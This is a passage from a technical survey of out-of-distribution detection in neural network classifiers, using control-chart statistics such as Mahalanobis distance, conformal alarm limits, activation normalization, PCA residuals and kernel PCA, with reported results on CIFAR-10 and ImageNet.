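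A larger cause was that Malinovskaya and colleagues built the reference set from the training images with the highest softmax scores, which people commonly read as the network's confidence. Each class has 5,000 training images, so a reference set of 2,000 contains only the 40% with the highest scores. These images lie close together near the centre of the class, and many ordinary images fall outside the region they cover. A set of 4,000 includes less typical images, so the region grows and both false alarms and detections fall.

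To test whether the size of the reference set also mattered, they drew reference images at random from the correctly classified training images and repeated this ten times. The Mahalanobis chart raised alarms on 21% of the test images at all three sizes, so size alone had no visible effect. Selecting for confidence had added 30 percentage points to the alarm rate at 2,000 images and 13 at 4,000. Random selection also reduced the detection rate from 79–92% to 62%, so much of the earlier detection rate came from an overly tight region.

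Misclassified images can't fully explain the gap between 21% and 5%. Even if the chart had raised an alarm on every one of them, it would still have had to raise one on about 13% of the correctly classified images to reach 21% overall.

The most likely remaining cause is that every reference image was also a training image. Near the network's output, training images form tight clusters, while images it wasn't trained on spread more widely. In a plot by Malinovskaya and colleagues, a sizeable region contains test images but no reference images, which fits this explanation. They didn't test it directly, which would require a reference set held out from training. Their simulated example is at least consistent with it. The classes in that example were far apart, the network made no mistakes on its training data, and the Mahalanobis chart raised alarms on 4 of 50 new normal observations, close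 to the nominal rate.

Merging all the classes into one reference set removes the dependence on the predicted class. With Mahalanobis depth, false alarms fell to 15%, but detection also fell, to 19%. A single region that covers ten separate clusters also covers the space between them, where many of the new images lie. With the merged set, projection depth detected only 1% or 2% of the new images.

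The chart did worse on text. Malinovskaya and colleagues trained a network to sort questions into four types, then tested whether the chart could detect two new types, abbreviations and locations. With 600 reference questions per class, the Mahalanobis chart raised alarms on 35% of test questions from the four known types and only 30% of questions from the new types. The network had learned features that separate the known types, and the new questions often resembled one of those types on these features. Changing the alarm limit can't fix this, because the layer doesn't contain the information needed to detect the new types.

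### One-class boundaries

A one-class classifier learns a boundary around the normal data without estimating a covariance matrix. *Embedded One-Class Classification for Deep Neural Network Representations* (Maboudou-Tchao, Senaratne and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to the activations of a hidden layer. The method trains the network for its ordinary task, freezes its weights, and then fits the boundary with support vector data description.

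That method looks for the smallest sphere that contains most of the reference points. It chooses a centre *c* and a radius *R* to minimise

*R*² + *C*(ξ₁ + ξ₂ + … + ξₙ)

subject to the squared distance of each point *i* from *c* being at most *R*² + ξᵢ. The slack ξᵢ, which can't be negative, lets a point lie outside the sphere at a cost set by the constant *C*. A kernel function usually replaces the ordinary distance, and the boundary can then bend around a cloud that isn't round. Maboudou-Tchao and colleagues also use a least-squares version, which penalises squared deviations from the sphere's surface and requires only the solution of a set of linear equations.

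They simulated shifts in the mean, in the covariance and in both, and compared the method with depth-based, density-based, covariance-based and other detectors. The method often missed few departures while accepting normal data at the nominal rate, though no method was best in every setting. That rate is encouraging after the CIFAR-10 results, but the simulated normal data follow the training distribution exactly.

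The experiments also included direct changes to the network's weights and changes in how it was trained, which can move the activations even when the inputs stay the same. Senaratne had noted in a 2025 conference abstract that points outside the boundary may indicate a change in either the data or the network's parameters. An operator can tell the two apart by rerunning a stored set of old inputs through the network. If their activations have moved, the network has changed.

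### Limits from held-out examples

For any of these statistics, an analyst can take the limit from examples that played no part in the fit. When examples are scarce, leave-one-out scoring makes use of all of them. The analyst removes one example, estimates the mean and covariance from the rest, computes T² for the removed example, and repeats this for every example in turn. No refitting is necessary in practice. If *d* is an example's T² from the ordinary fit, its leave-one-out value is

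*n*²(*n* − 2)*d* / [(*n* − 1)((*n* − 1)² − *nd*)]

With 200 examples, a *d* of 49.8 becomes about 67, and a *d* of 149 becomes about 610, both close to the averages for new data. The 99th percentile of the corrected values is a far better alarm limit than that of the original values. The correction applies only to the estimates of the mean and covariance. If the network trained on the examples, their activations are still unusually tightly clustered, and removing that effect would require retraining the network without each example in turn.

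Setting aside a separate calibration set solves both problems if the network didn't train on it. The analyst fits the monitor on one set of normal examples and computes its score *s* on *n* others. Burger (2025), in *Distribution-Free Process Monitoring with Conformal Prediction*, proposes this as a replacement for the Hotelling chart and its assumption of normality. The method is called conformal because it uses the conformal p-value, which ranks a new input x among the calibration examples:

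p-value = (1 + number of calibration examples with *s*(xᵢ) ≥ *s*(x)) / (*n* + 1)

The chart raises an alarm when the p-value is at most the chosen false-alarm rate α. If three of 199 calibration examples score at least as high as the new input, the p-value is (3 + 1)/(199 + 1) = 0.02, which raises an alarm at a 5% rate but not at 1%. Equivalently, the chart raises an alarm when the score exceeds a control limit, which is the ⌈(1 − α)(*n* + 1)⌉-th smallest of the *n* calibration scores, where the brackets mean rounding up. For 199 examples and a 1% rate, the limit is the 198th smallest score.

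The guarantee requires the scores to be exchangeable, meaning that their joint probability doesn't depend on their order. The score of a new normal input is then equally likely to take any rank among the *n* + 1 scores, so its p-value is at most α with probability at most α. The scores needn't be Gaussian, and the covariance estimate needn't be accurate. A poor estimate makes the monitor miss more faults but doesn't invalidate the false-alarm rate. Independent examples from one source are exchangeable, but successive tokens of a text generally aren't. The section on streams covers this problem.

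With *n* calibration examples, the smallest possible p-value is 1/(*n* + 1). A chart therefore needs at least 99 calibration examples to raise any alarm at a 1% false-alarm rate, and at least 370 at the traditional rate of 0.0027.

### How far one calibration set can be off

The guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets an engineer might have drawn, but a deployed monitor uses only one. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (Bates, Candès and colleagues, 2021) describes how the true false-alarm rate varies between sets. If the scores are continuous, it follows a Beta distribution with parameters ℓ and *n* + 1 − ℓ, where ℓ is (*n* + 1)α rounded down.

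With 100 calibration examples and a nominal false-alarm rate of 10%, the true rate exceeds 15% for about 5.5% of calibration sets. Smaller nominal rates need many more examples. With 1,600 examples and a nominal rate of 1%, the true rate still exceeds 1.5% for about 3% of sets. Bates and colleagues show that the relative spread of the true rate across calibration sets is roughly 1/√(*n*α), where *n* is the number of calibration examples and α is the nominal rate. An engineer therefore needs about 10,000 examples to keep the spread near 10% at a nominal rate of 1%.

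They also give a correction for engineers who need assurance about the false-alarm rate with their own calibration set. It raises the p-values enough that, with a chosen probability such as 90%, the false-alarm rate is at most α for every choice of α. With 1,000 calibration examples, an ordinary p-value of 0.025 becomes about 0.038. Fewer inputs then have p-values below α, so the chart misses more faults.

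The same distinction affects the average run length. *Statistical process control via p-values* (Nguyen and Wang, 2026) proves that the average run length is at least 1/α if each p-value remains valid given everything observed earlier. If each p-value is valid only on its own, and the p-values may depend on each other in any way, the guaranteed minimum is (1 + 1/α)/2. At α = 1%, the two minimums are 100 and 50.5 observations. Ordinary conformal p-values don't meet the stronger condition once the calibration set is fixed. If that set happens to give a true false alarm rate of 1.5%, there will be a false alarm about every 67 observations.

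### When calibration and new data differ in kind

Exchangeability can fail even when every calibration example is normal. Choi, Kim and Dubrawski (2026) measured one such failure in *Towards Universal Representation-Based Process Control*, using short segments of time series called windows. A pretrained network converts each window into a vector, and a density estimate scores how unusual the vector is compared with those of normal windows. The monitored process is an external time series, mostly simulated in their experiments, rather than the network itself.

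The windows contained between 64 and 720 time steps. With calibration windows of all lengths pooled and a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, the measured rate was 8.0% for windows of 64 steps and 2.55% for windows of 336. The average over the eight lengths was 4.6%, which would look satisfactory if only the overall rate were checked. The scores depended on window length, so a short window's score wasn't exchangeable with those in the pooled calibration set.

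Choi and colleagues solved this by comparing each window only with calibration windows of the same length. The measured rates were then between 4.0% and 5.8% at every length. Prompts also vary in length, and an average over 10 tokens generally varies more than an average over 1,000. A monitor that averages activations over tokens may therefore need separate limits for short and long prompts.

The same principle applies to separate limits for each class, provided that calibration examples are assigned to classes in the same way as new inputs. The CIFAR-10 experiment didn't meet this condition, because it grouped new images by predicted class, whether or not the prediction was correct, but excluded misclassified images from the reference sets. A conformal version would group held-out images by predicted class and keep the misclassified ones. This would lower the average false-alarm rate to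 the nominal 5%. It would also widen the normal region, so the chart would detect fewer of the new images than the 73% to 93% that Malinovskaya and colleagues measured at much higher false-alarm rates.

Each additional group needs its own calibration examples. At a false-alarm rate of 1% per class, ten classes require at least 990 held-out examples in total, and about 100,000 to keep the relative spread of each class's false-alarm rate near 10%.

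## Hotelling-type distances in image classifiers, and a test of their assumptions

Estimating a separate normal region for each class requires many reference examples per class. Most machine-learning detectors need fewer examples because they give each class its own mean but use one covariance matrix for all classes. This shared matrix describes every class well only if all classes spread around their means in the same way. In many strong image classifiers they don't, and the detector then misses abnormal inputs it could have caught.

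### One mean per class, one covariance for all

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, introduced the standard version. They computed a mean m_c for each class from the penultimate-layer activations of its training images. They then subtracted from each image's activation the mean of its own class, and estimated one covariance matrix Σ from all the differences together. The squared distance from a new activation x to class *c* is

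D_c(x) = (x − m_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − m_c)

This is the full Mahalanobis distance in matrix form, where Σ⁻¹ is the inverse of the covariance matrix. The detector uses the smallest D_c over all classes as its score and raises an alarm when even the nearest class is too far away.

Lee and colleagues justified the Gaussian model by the form of the classifier. Multiplying out the formula gives

D_c(x) = xᵀΣ⁻¹x − 2m_cᵀΣ⁻¹x + m_cᵀΣ⁻¹m_c

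The term xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the same for every class, so it cancels when classes are compared. The remaining terms are linear in x, like the score a softmax classifier computes for each class. A softmax classifier can therefore give the exact class probabilities if each class is Gaussian with the same covariance.

A softmax classifier doesn't imply that the activations are Gaussian. The softmax depends only on how the classes compare with one another, so many non-Gaussian distributions fit the same softmax. An alarm depends partly on a term that cancels in that comparison. Lee and colleagues claimed only that the activations might be Gaussian. They also found that assigning each image to the nearest class mean was about as accurate as using the softmax. This supports the positions of the class means, but it is weak evidence about how far normal images stray from them.

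Papers in this field count normal inputs as positives, which makes their error rates easy to misread. A true-positive rate of 95% means the detector accepts 95% of normal inputs and raises false alarms on the other 5%. The false-positive rate at that setting, often written FPR@95, is the share of abnormal inputs that the detector accepts as normal. In control-chart terms, it is the miss rate at a 5% false-alarm rate.

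Lee and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested whether the detector flagged photographs of house numbers as abnormal. At a 5% false-alarm rate, softmax confidence missed 67.5% of them and the distance to the nearest class missed 45.5%. Two additions reduced the miss rate to 3.6%. One combined distances from several layers, with weights fitted on validation samples. The other changed each image slightly to bring its activation closer to the nearest class, which separated normal from abnormal images more clearly. Most later work uses only the penultimate layer and leaves the images unchanged, so 45.5% is the fairer baseline for it.

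### Classes as operating modes

A single ellipse around all the normal data is unreliable for a plant with several operating modes, as it is for a classifier with several classes. Zhang and colleagues describe two solutions. One is to transform the readings so that the clusters merge into one, for example by standardizing each reading against its nearest neighbours in the reference data. The other is to identify the current mode and then apply a model fitted to that mode alone.

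Lee and colleagues' detector combines these solutions by subtracting the class means to merge the clusters and choosing the smallest distance to identify the mode. But subtracting the means is not enough if the modes differ in other ways, and Zhang and colleagues note that they generally also differ in covariance and distribution shape.

Both fields also have to deal with modes missing from the reference data. Zhang and colleagues point out that mixture models, which represent each mode by its own component, need data from every potential mode before training. Otherwise, a healthy new product would look like a fault. If engineers instead refit a single PCA model to each new mode, the model can lose the directions that mattered in earlier modes. Zhang and colleagues counter this by penalising changes to those directions, which works if the modes are similar enough to share directions.

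A new class is easier to add to the image detector. Lee and colleagues compute its mean and then update the shared covariance, giving the new class's covariance a weight of 1/(*C* + 1) when there are already *C* classes. The old class means stay the same, but the normal region of every old class changes slightly because it depends on the shared covariance.

### Near-distribution inputs and the relative distance

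The nearest-class distance works best on inputs that differ greatly from the training data, such as house numbers shown to a classifier of animals and vehicles. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) studied inputs that resemble the training data but belong to new classes. The distance had an AUROC of only 0.75 for a network trained on CIFAR-100, with CIFAR-10 images as the abnormal inputs.

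They split the distance into the contributions from each eigenvector of the covariance matrix. In the 120 directions with the largest variances, the contributions were clearly larger for abnormal images than for normal ones. In the remaining directions, the average contributions were similar for both groups, and their sum was large enough to obscure the difference in the first 120.

Their solution was to fit one more Gaussian to all the training data, ignoring the class labels, and subtract the squared distance D₀ to it:

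relative distance = smallest D_c − D₀

Suppose two classes have centres ten standard deviations apart along one of 1,000 directions and coincide in the other 999. An input midway between the centres is five standard deviations from each. As in the earlier example of dilution, this adds only 25 to a squared distance that averages about 1,000. In the 999 common directions, D_c and D₀ use the same mean and variance, so their contributions cancel. Along the remaining direction, the midway input lies at the overall mean and adds nothing to D₀, so the relative distance is 25. For an input at either class centre, it is about −1.

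The subtraction raised the AUROC from 0.75 to 0.81 on CIFAR-100 and from 0.53 to 0.69 on a genomics benchmark. The gain was often larger for networks pretrained on broad data and not yet adapted to the task. With a pretrained language model on a test of customer-request types, the AUROC rose from 0.75 to 0.92. After fine-tuning on the same task, the plain distance alone reached 0.98 and the subtraction no longer helped. Ren and colleagues conjecture that fine-tuning removes many of the features that don't separate the classes. On the genomics benchmark, however, the subtraction still helped after fine-tuning, raising the AUROC from 0.56 to 0.72.

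A monitor can also get worse while the network improves. In the genomics network, test accuracy rose from 82% to 86% between two points in training, while the plain distance's AUROC fell from 0.66 to 0.53. Anyone who retrains a network therefore has to retest the monitor as well as refit it.

The subtraction can hide shifts along the common directions. In the example, a shift of 20 standard deviations along one of them would add 400 to both D_c and D₀, leaving the relative distance unchanged. Müller and Hein (2025), in *Mahalanobis++*, report results consistent with this for ResNet-101, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet, which has over a million photographs in 1,000 classes. The relative distance lowered the miss rate from 73% to 63% on abnormal images similar to ImageNet's, but raised it from 28% to 51% on dissimilar ones.

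A process engineer might compute T² on the 120 useful directions alone, but it is hard to know which directions to keep for another network. Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2025), in *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, repeated the detection test on several image models with only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. Some models needed only a few of the highest-variance directions, while others needed most of them. For one vision transformer, an image model built like the language models described earlier, detection worked best with mainly the low-variance directions that Ren and colleagues had found unhelpful.

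### Testing for Gaussian classes with equal covariance

A classifier's accuracy poorly predicts how well this detector will work on it. Müller and Hein compared two vision transformers, SwinV2-B (87.1% ImageNet accuracy) and ViT-augreg (84.5%), the latter trained with carefully tuned data augmentation and regularization. For abnormal inputs they used NINCO, a collection whose makers removed images containing ImageNet objects. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the plain nearest-class distance missed 58.2% of these images with SwinV2 and 31.3% with the ViT.

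Müller and Hein suspected that SwinV2's activations violated the detector's assumptions that each class is Gaussian and that all classes have the same covariance. They began with the norm of each activation, the square root of the sum of its squared coordinates. A Gaussian vector with many coordinates has a nearly constant norm. For example, with 1,024 independent standard normal coordinates, the norm averages 32 with a standard deviation of 0.7.

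They drew simulated activations from the fitted model and compared their norms with those of the real activations. The simulated norms barely varied within a class. SwinV2's real norms varied far more, both within and between classes, and had heavy tails. ViT-augreg's real norms behaved roughly as a Gaussian model predicts.

Müller and Hein then examined individual directions with quantile-quantile (QQ) plots, which compare the sorted data with the values expected from a normal distribution. Normal data lie on a straight line. They subtracted each class's mean, divided by the standard deviation, and plotted three directions for each model. The data from SwinV2 and DeiT3, another vision transformer, had much heavier tails than a normal distribution, while the data from ViT-augreg stayed close to the line.

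The plots pool all the classes, so they can't show which of the two assumptions is violated. A mixture of narrow and wide Gaussian classes also has heavy tails. The varying norms within single classes are clearer evidence that the classes themselves aren't Gaussian.

For the assumption of equal covariance, Müller and Hein computed a variance deviation score:

score = average of (class variance / shared variance − 1)²

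The average is over all classes and over random directions, after rescaling the space so that the shared variance is the same in every direction. SwinV2 scored 0.26, which has a square root of 0.51, so a class's variance typically differed from the shared variance by about half. DeiT3 scored 0.24 and ViT-augreg 0.05. Sampling error would contribute only about 0.002 for Gaussian classes with as many images as ImageNet's, so it can't explain even ViT-augreg's score alone.

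Unequal variances cause false alarms in some classes and missed departures in others. Suppose one class has a standard deviation of 2 along some direction and another has 0.5. The pooled variance is 2.125, so a chart of that direction with a nominal 1% limit signals when an input is more than 3.76 units from its class mean. About 6% of the wide class lies beyond that limit, and practically none of the narrow class. An input 3 units from the narrow class's mean raises no alarm, even though it is six of that class's standard deviations away.

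### Why blank images can look normal

If unequal norms cause the problem, making them equal should help. Müller and Hein's method, Mahalanobis++, divides each activation by its norm before estimating the class means and the covariance, and does the same to each new activation. This reduced SwinV2's miss rate on NINCO from 58.2% to 31.3%.

Before that change, SwinV2's distances increased strongly with the norm of the activation, whether the image was normal or not. Normal images with large activation norms therefore raised the 5% limit, and abnormal images with small norms fell below it.

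To isolate the effect, Müller and Hein multiplied the activations of the NINCO images by a constant and left those of the normal images unchanged. When they doubled the NINCO activations, the detector flagged every NINCO image as abnormal. When they halved the activations or shrank them to zero, it accepted every one of these images as normal.

A vector of zeros can look like a normal photograph's activations because, in many dimensions, normal points lie far from their class mean. Suppose there are 1,000 coordinates, each with variance 1 within a class, and the class means lie in perpendicular directions at distance 25 from the origin. A normal activation's squared distance from its class mean averages 1,000, because 1,000 small deviations add up, and the 5% limit is about 1,075. The zero vector has none of those deviations, and its squared distance from any class mean is 25² = 625, well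 inside the limit.

In the same example, a typical normal activation has a squared norm of 1,000 + 625 = 1,625. An abnormal activation with that norm, perpendicular to every class mean, has a squared distance of 1,625 + 625 = 2,250 and raises an alarm. Halving its length reduces the squared distance to 406 + 625 = 1,031, which raises no alarm. Dividing each activation by its norm makes the two versions identical, and both are again clearly abnormal.

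Blank images, such as entirely black or single-coloured pictures, often produce weak responses throughout a network and so a short activation vector at the end. Müller and Hein ran 17 tests with synthetic images of this kind and with noise, counting a test as failed if the detector missed at least 10% of the images. The plain distance failed 10 tests with SwinV2 and 14 with a version of CLIP, a model pretrained on images and their captions. After normalization, it failed none with either model.

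Abnormal inputs don't always produce short activations, though. Müller and Hein found that natural images from outside the training classes often have longer activations than ImageNet images do. An alarm triggered only by short activations would therefore catch blank images but miss many ordinary photographs of unfamiliar objects.

Normalization also makes the class variances more alike. If the activations in one class are 1.5 times as long as those in another but otherwise have the same pattern, their variances are 2.25 times as large. Dividing by the norm removes that difference. SwinV2's variance deviation score fell from 0.26 to 0.12 and DeiT3's from 0.24 to 0.15, while ViT-augreg's stayed at 0.05. The QQ plots of SwinV2 and DeiT3 also moved closer to the straight line.

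### Results across models

Müller and Hein tested 44 ImageNet classifiers against five sets of abnormal images. Normalization lowered the average miss rate for 41 of the classifiers. Across all 44, the mean miss rate fell from 42.5% to 34.9% on the five sets together and from 53.8% to 42.9% on NINCO. They consider NINCO the cleaner test because most of the other sets contain some images of ImageNet classes. The best model on NINCO, a large convolutional network, still missed 18.4% of abnormal images when 5% of normal images raised false alarms.

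Normalization also removed much of the benefit of subtracting the class-blind distance. On NINCO, the relative distance had an average miss rate of 49.2% before normalization, compared with 53.8% for the plain distance. After normalization, the two rates were almost equal, at 43.2% and 42.9%.

The table combines Müller and Hein's deviation scores with their miss rates for six models, all pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet.

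| Model | Accuracy | Deviation score, raw | Deviation score, normalized | NINCO miss rate, raw | NINCO miss rate, normalized |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SwinV2-B | 87.1% | 0.26 | 0.12 | 58.2% | 31.3% |
| DeiT3-B | 86.7% | 0.24 | 0.15 | 52.5% | 38.8% |
| ConvNeXtV2-B | 87.6% | 0.23 | 0.18 | 30.3% | 22.4% |
| EVA02-B | 88.7% | 0.21 | 0.14 | 31.7% | 23.8% |
| ViT-augreg2 | 85.1% | 0.14 | 0.07 | 69.8% | 45.9% |
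| ViT-augreg | 84.5% | 0.05 | 0.05 | 31.3% | 35.7% |

The last two rows are the most informative comparison because both models have the same architecture and started from the same pretrained weights, but differ in the learning rate and augmentations of the final training stage. ViT-augreg2 is slightly more accurate, but its norms vary much more and its raw miss rate is more than twice as high. Changes to training that slightly improve the classifier can therefore make the monitor much worse.

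Unequal covariance is only part of the explanation. In the table, ConvNeXtV2 and ViT-augreg have similar raw miss rates despite deviation scores of 0.23 and 0.05. The scores help explain why normalization improves a particular model, but they don't reliably predict which of two models will work better. The scaling experiment is stronger evidence for the role of the norm, because it changed only the norm.

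Independent work broadly confirms the gain from normalization. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 detection scores, mostly on small image datasets. Normalization improved the Mahalanobis distance in 93% of comparisons on a convolutional network and 61% on a vision transformer, but rarely moved the distance into the leading group of scores. On ImageNet, the normalized distance was the best score in 34% of cases, more often than any other score, while the raw distance was best in 6%.

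### What normalization discards and what it leaves

After dividing by the norm, the detector cannot detect a departure that changes only the length of an activation. In some networks, that length was useful for detection. For ResNet-50, normalization lowered the miss rate from 75.5% to 65.4% on abnormal images similar to ImageNet's but raised it from 32.2% to 43.0% on dissimilar ones, and the overall result was slightly worse. The other two models that didn't benefit were both trained with augreg, and their norms had caused few problems before normalization.

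Janiak and colleagues make the amount of normalization adjustable by dividing by a power β of the norm:

normalized activation = z / ‖z‖^β

Here z is the raw activation and ‖z‖ is its norm. Setting β = 0 leaves the activation unchanged, and β = 1 gives Mahalanobis++. With β = 0.5, activations of length 20 and 80 would differ in length by a factor of two instead of four. The best β depended on the model and the dataset. β was chosen using only normal data, based on the number of directions in which activations vary locally and how quickly the within-class variances fall from largest to smallest. This choice typically did better than fixing β at 0 or 1.

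No choice of β makes the classes exactly Gaussian. With β = 1, every activation lies on the surface of a sphere, so the activations can't follow a Gaussian distribution in the full space. Normalization doesn't make the covariances equal either. SwinV2's score after normalization is still 0.12, which means that a class's variance typically differs from the shared one by about 35%.

Using only the distance to the nearest class also discards the distances to all the others. Kim and Yoon (2026), in *MahaVar*, observe that a normal image is usually close to one class mean and far from the rest, whereas an abnormal image tends not to be clearly closest to any one class. They add the variance of the distances across classes to the normalized score, which improved detection on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Their explanation assumes that the class means are all equally far apart, which is possible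 for 1,000 classes only in a layer with at least 999 coordinates. A base-size vision transformer has 768, and the difference in variance between normal and abnormal images is indeed weaker there.

All of these comparisons measure ranking, which doesn't show that a limit is calibrated. An evaluation at a 95% true-positive rate sets the limit on normal held-out images, so the false-alarm rate is 5% by construction. This evaluation doesn't test a limit calculated from the chi-squared distribution or from the training images, so an operator still needs held-out images after normalization.

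A limit that is correct on average can still be wrong for particular classes. When Müller and Hein set the limit to reject 5% of ImageNet's normal test images, the images rejected with SwinV2 came from only 634 of the 1,000 classes, or 728 after normalization. If all 50,000 validation images were equally likely to be rejected, the rejected images would come from about 920 classes. Some classes have false-alarm rates well above 5%, while the limit is so loose for others that none of their normal images are rejected. Separate limits for each class would correct this, but ImageNet's 50 validation images per class are too few for a conformal limit at a 1% false-alarm rate.

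## Residual statistics on deep features

Unlike the Mahalanobis distance, SPE doesn't divide by estimated variances. Machine-learning researchers compute it on network layers under names such as "reconstruction error". It works well on some networks but hardly better than chance on others. Researchers trying to explain the failures have developed several modified versions.

### Feature reconstruction error

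In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection With Subspace Techniques And Probabilistic Modeling Of Features*, Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo (2020) fitted PCA to the activations of training images at one layer. They scored each new activation by its feature reconstruction error, which is the length of its residual. The square of this score is SPE, so both rank inputs in the same order.

Ndiour and colleagues use the residual of activations for the same reason process engineers use residuals, to catch anomalies that look normal within the principal subspace. Their paper sets no control limits. It cites *A User's Guide to Principal Components* by J. Edward Jackson, who co-wrote the 1979 paper on control limits for residuals, but only as a general reference on PCA.

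The same researchers extended the method in *Subspace Modeling for Fast Out-of-Distribution and Anomaly Detection* (Ndiour, Ahuja and Tickoo, 2022) by fitting a separate subspace to each class. The table gives their results for a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, with photographs of house numbers as the abnormal inputs. The kernel column is for a nonlinear version of the residual, explained below.

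| Layer | Coordinates | Components for 99.5% of variance | AUROC, residual | AUROC, kernel residual | AUROC, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest the output | 512 | 29 | 0.97 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| Middle | 256 | 239 | 0.49 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Earliest | 512 | 463 | 0.77 | 0.99 | 0.95 |

The residual outperforms the Mahalanobis distance near the output but is no better than chance in the middle layer. Ndiour and colleagues attribute this failure to curved, non-Gaussian data in the earlier layers, and the strong kernel results support their explanation. The number of components may also matter. Keeping 99.5% of the variance leaves only 17 residual directions in the middle layer, so most departures fall inside the principal subspace.

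The best layer varied between networks, so an engineer can't assume that a layer that suits one will suit another. In a network trained to read house numbers, the residual outperformed the Mahalanobis distance at the two layers nearest the output but did worse at the earliest one.

SPE also has an advantage at the layer nearest the output. The training activations there span only 85 of the 512 dimensions, so their covariance matrix has no inverse, but SPE includes any movement in the other directions in full.

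Convolutional layers compute the same features at many positions in the image, so one must also choose how much to pool across positions. A layer with 256 features on an 8-by-8 grid produces 16,384 numbers. Average pooling replaces the values at neighbouring positions with their mean, and pooling over the whole grid leaves 256 numbers. This makes the covariance matrix much easier to estimate, but it divides the effect of a change at a single position by 64. In 2020 Ndiour and colleagues found that results with the Mahalanobis distance depended strongly on the amount of pooling, and they reported the best one.

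SPE can require little computation. With 29 components and 512 coordinates, the projections take about 15,000 multiplications per image, compared with about 262,000 for a distance with a full 512-by-512 matrix. With 463 components, they take about 237,000, so the saving is small. Using a separate subspace for each class adds computation if the monitor has to check all of them.

In 2022 Ndiour and colleagues also applied the method to industrial inspection, using MVTec, a collection of photographs of manufactured items and materials, some with defects. They took activations from a network pretrained on ImageNet and fitted PCA only to those from defect-free photographs. The residual's AUROC averaged 0.984 over 15 kinds of item, compared with 0.991 for PatchCore, a more complex method that stores a bank of normal features. On photographs of magnetic tiles, the residual scored higher, at 0.992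 compared with 0.979 for PatchCore.

### Adding the residual to the class scores

Virtual-logit matching (ViM), introduced in 2022, adds the residual to the class scores, called logits, that the softmax turns into probabilities. As Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe it, ViM treats the length of the residual outside a single principal subspace as the logit of an extra, "virtual" class. The probability of the virtual class is then a measure of how abnormal the input is:

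P(virtual class) = e^v / (e^v + e^l₁ + … + e^l_C)

Here l₁ to l_C are the ordinary logits and v is the residual's length, scaled to be comparable with them. If an image has logits of 6, 2 and 1 for three classes, and v is 4, the virtual class gets a probability of 12%. If the residual is twice as long, so that v is 8, the probability rises to 88%. If v stays at 4 but the largest logit is 3 instead of 6, the probability is 64%. The same residual therefore gives the virtual class a higher probability when no ordinary class has a large logit.

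Ranking inputs by this probability is equivalent to ranking them by

v − log(e^l₁ + … + e^l_C)

The second term is the energy score, which many detectors use alone. ViM thus resembles the combined index of T² and SPE and has a similar weakness, in that a large logit can cancel a large residual.

*Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Fang, Tao and colleagues, 2024) compares ViM, which uses a residual, with other methods on ResNet-50, a convolutional network trained on ImageNet. The abnormal images come from four collections, one of wildlife, one of textures and two of scenes. At a 5% false-alarm rate, ViM missed 15% of the texture images, compared with 54% for the energy score. But it did worse than the energy score on the other three collections, and its average miss rate was 62%, against 58%.

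### Why a linear residual fails

On that network, the plain PCA residual had an AUROC of only 0.57 and missed 84% of the abnormal images.

Abnormal activations can lie inside the principal subspace. When one PCA model covers all classes, differences between the class means account for much of the variance, so the principal subspace contains most of those differences. For example, an image of an unfamiliar animal might have an activation halfway between the means for dogs and horses. If both means lie in the principal subspace, so does the midpoint, and its SPE is zero. A separate subspace for each class can avoid this, which may partly explain why the residual worked better near the output of the CIFAR-10 network than on ImageNet.

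Normal activations can also follow a curve. Suppose they are spread evenly around a circle of radius 1. If an analyst keeps two components, the principal subspace is the whole plane of the circle, and SPE is zero everywhere in it. T² is also zero at the centre, so neither statistic flags that point, even though it is one unit away from every normal activation. Keeping one component is worse, because normal activations then have an SPE of up to 1 while the centre still has an SPE of zero.

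The residual also depends on the activation's length. Short activations, which blank images often produce, can have small residuals because all their coordinates are small. Fang and colleagues found that dividing each activation by its length before PCA, as Mahalanobis++ does before computing distances, reduced the average miss rate from 84% to 58%. Their explanation is that the mean of the normal activations, which PCA subtracts from every input, is a poor centre for abnormal activations of very different length.

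### Kernel PCA

Kernel PCA handles curved data by computing nonlinear coordinates and applying ordinary PCA to them. In the circle example, adding a third coordinate equal to the squared distance from the centre is enough. This coordinate is 1 for every normal point, so the normal data lie in a plane. It is 0 at the centre, which therefore lies one unit from the plane and has an SPE of 1.

With real activations nobody knows in advance which coordinates to add. Fang and colleagues used the Gaussian kernel, which measures the similarity of two activations z₁ and z₂ as

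k(z₁, z₂) = exp(−γ‖z₁ − z₂‖²)

The similarity is 1 for identical activations and approaches 0 as the distance between them grows, and γ controls how quickly it falls. Exact kernel PCA needs the similarity of every pair of training images, which for ImageNet's 1.28 million images means a table of about 1.6 trillion entries.

They avoided the table by computing 4,096 new coordinates for each length-normalised activation. For each coordinate, they took a random weighted sum of the activation's entries, added a random offset, and took the cosine of the result. The dot product of two images' coordinates approximates their Gaussian similarity, so the analyst can apply ordinary PCA to these coordinates and compute SPE.

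In a second paper, *Kernel PCA for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) replaced the random coordinates with similarities to 2,048 training images, called landmarks. They chose the images with the weakest class scores from the network. The average miss rate on ResNet-50 was 38% with these landmarks, compared with 50% with random landmarks and 58% with those that had the strongest class scores. Their explanation is that the weakly scored images lie near the edge of the normal region, where an accurate boundary matters most.

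The next table gives average results on the four abnormal collections for ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Miss rates are at a 5% false-alarm rate.

| Score | ResNet-50 miss rate | ResNet-50 AUROC | Transformer miss rate | Transformer AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Energy (class scores only) | 58% | 0.86 | 41% | 0.88 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 87% | 0.55 | 43% | 0.91 |
| PCA residual | 84% | 0.57 | – | – |
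| PCA residual, normalised length | 58% | 0.84 | – | – |
| ViM | 62% | 0.86 | 39% | 0.90 |
| Kernel PCA, random coordinates | 49% | 0.88 | 51% | 0.87 |
| Kernel PCA, landmarks | 38% | 0.91 | 42% | 0.89 |

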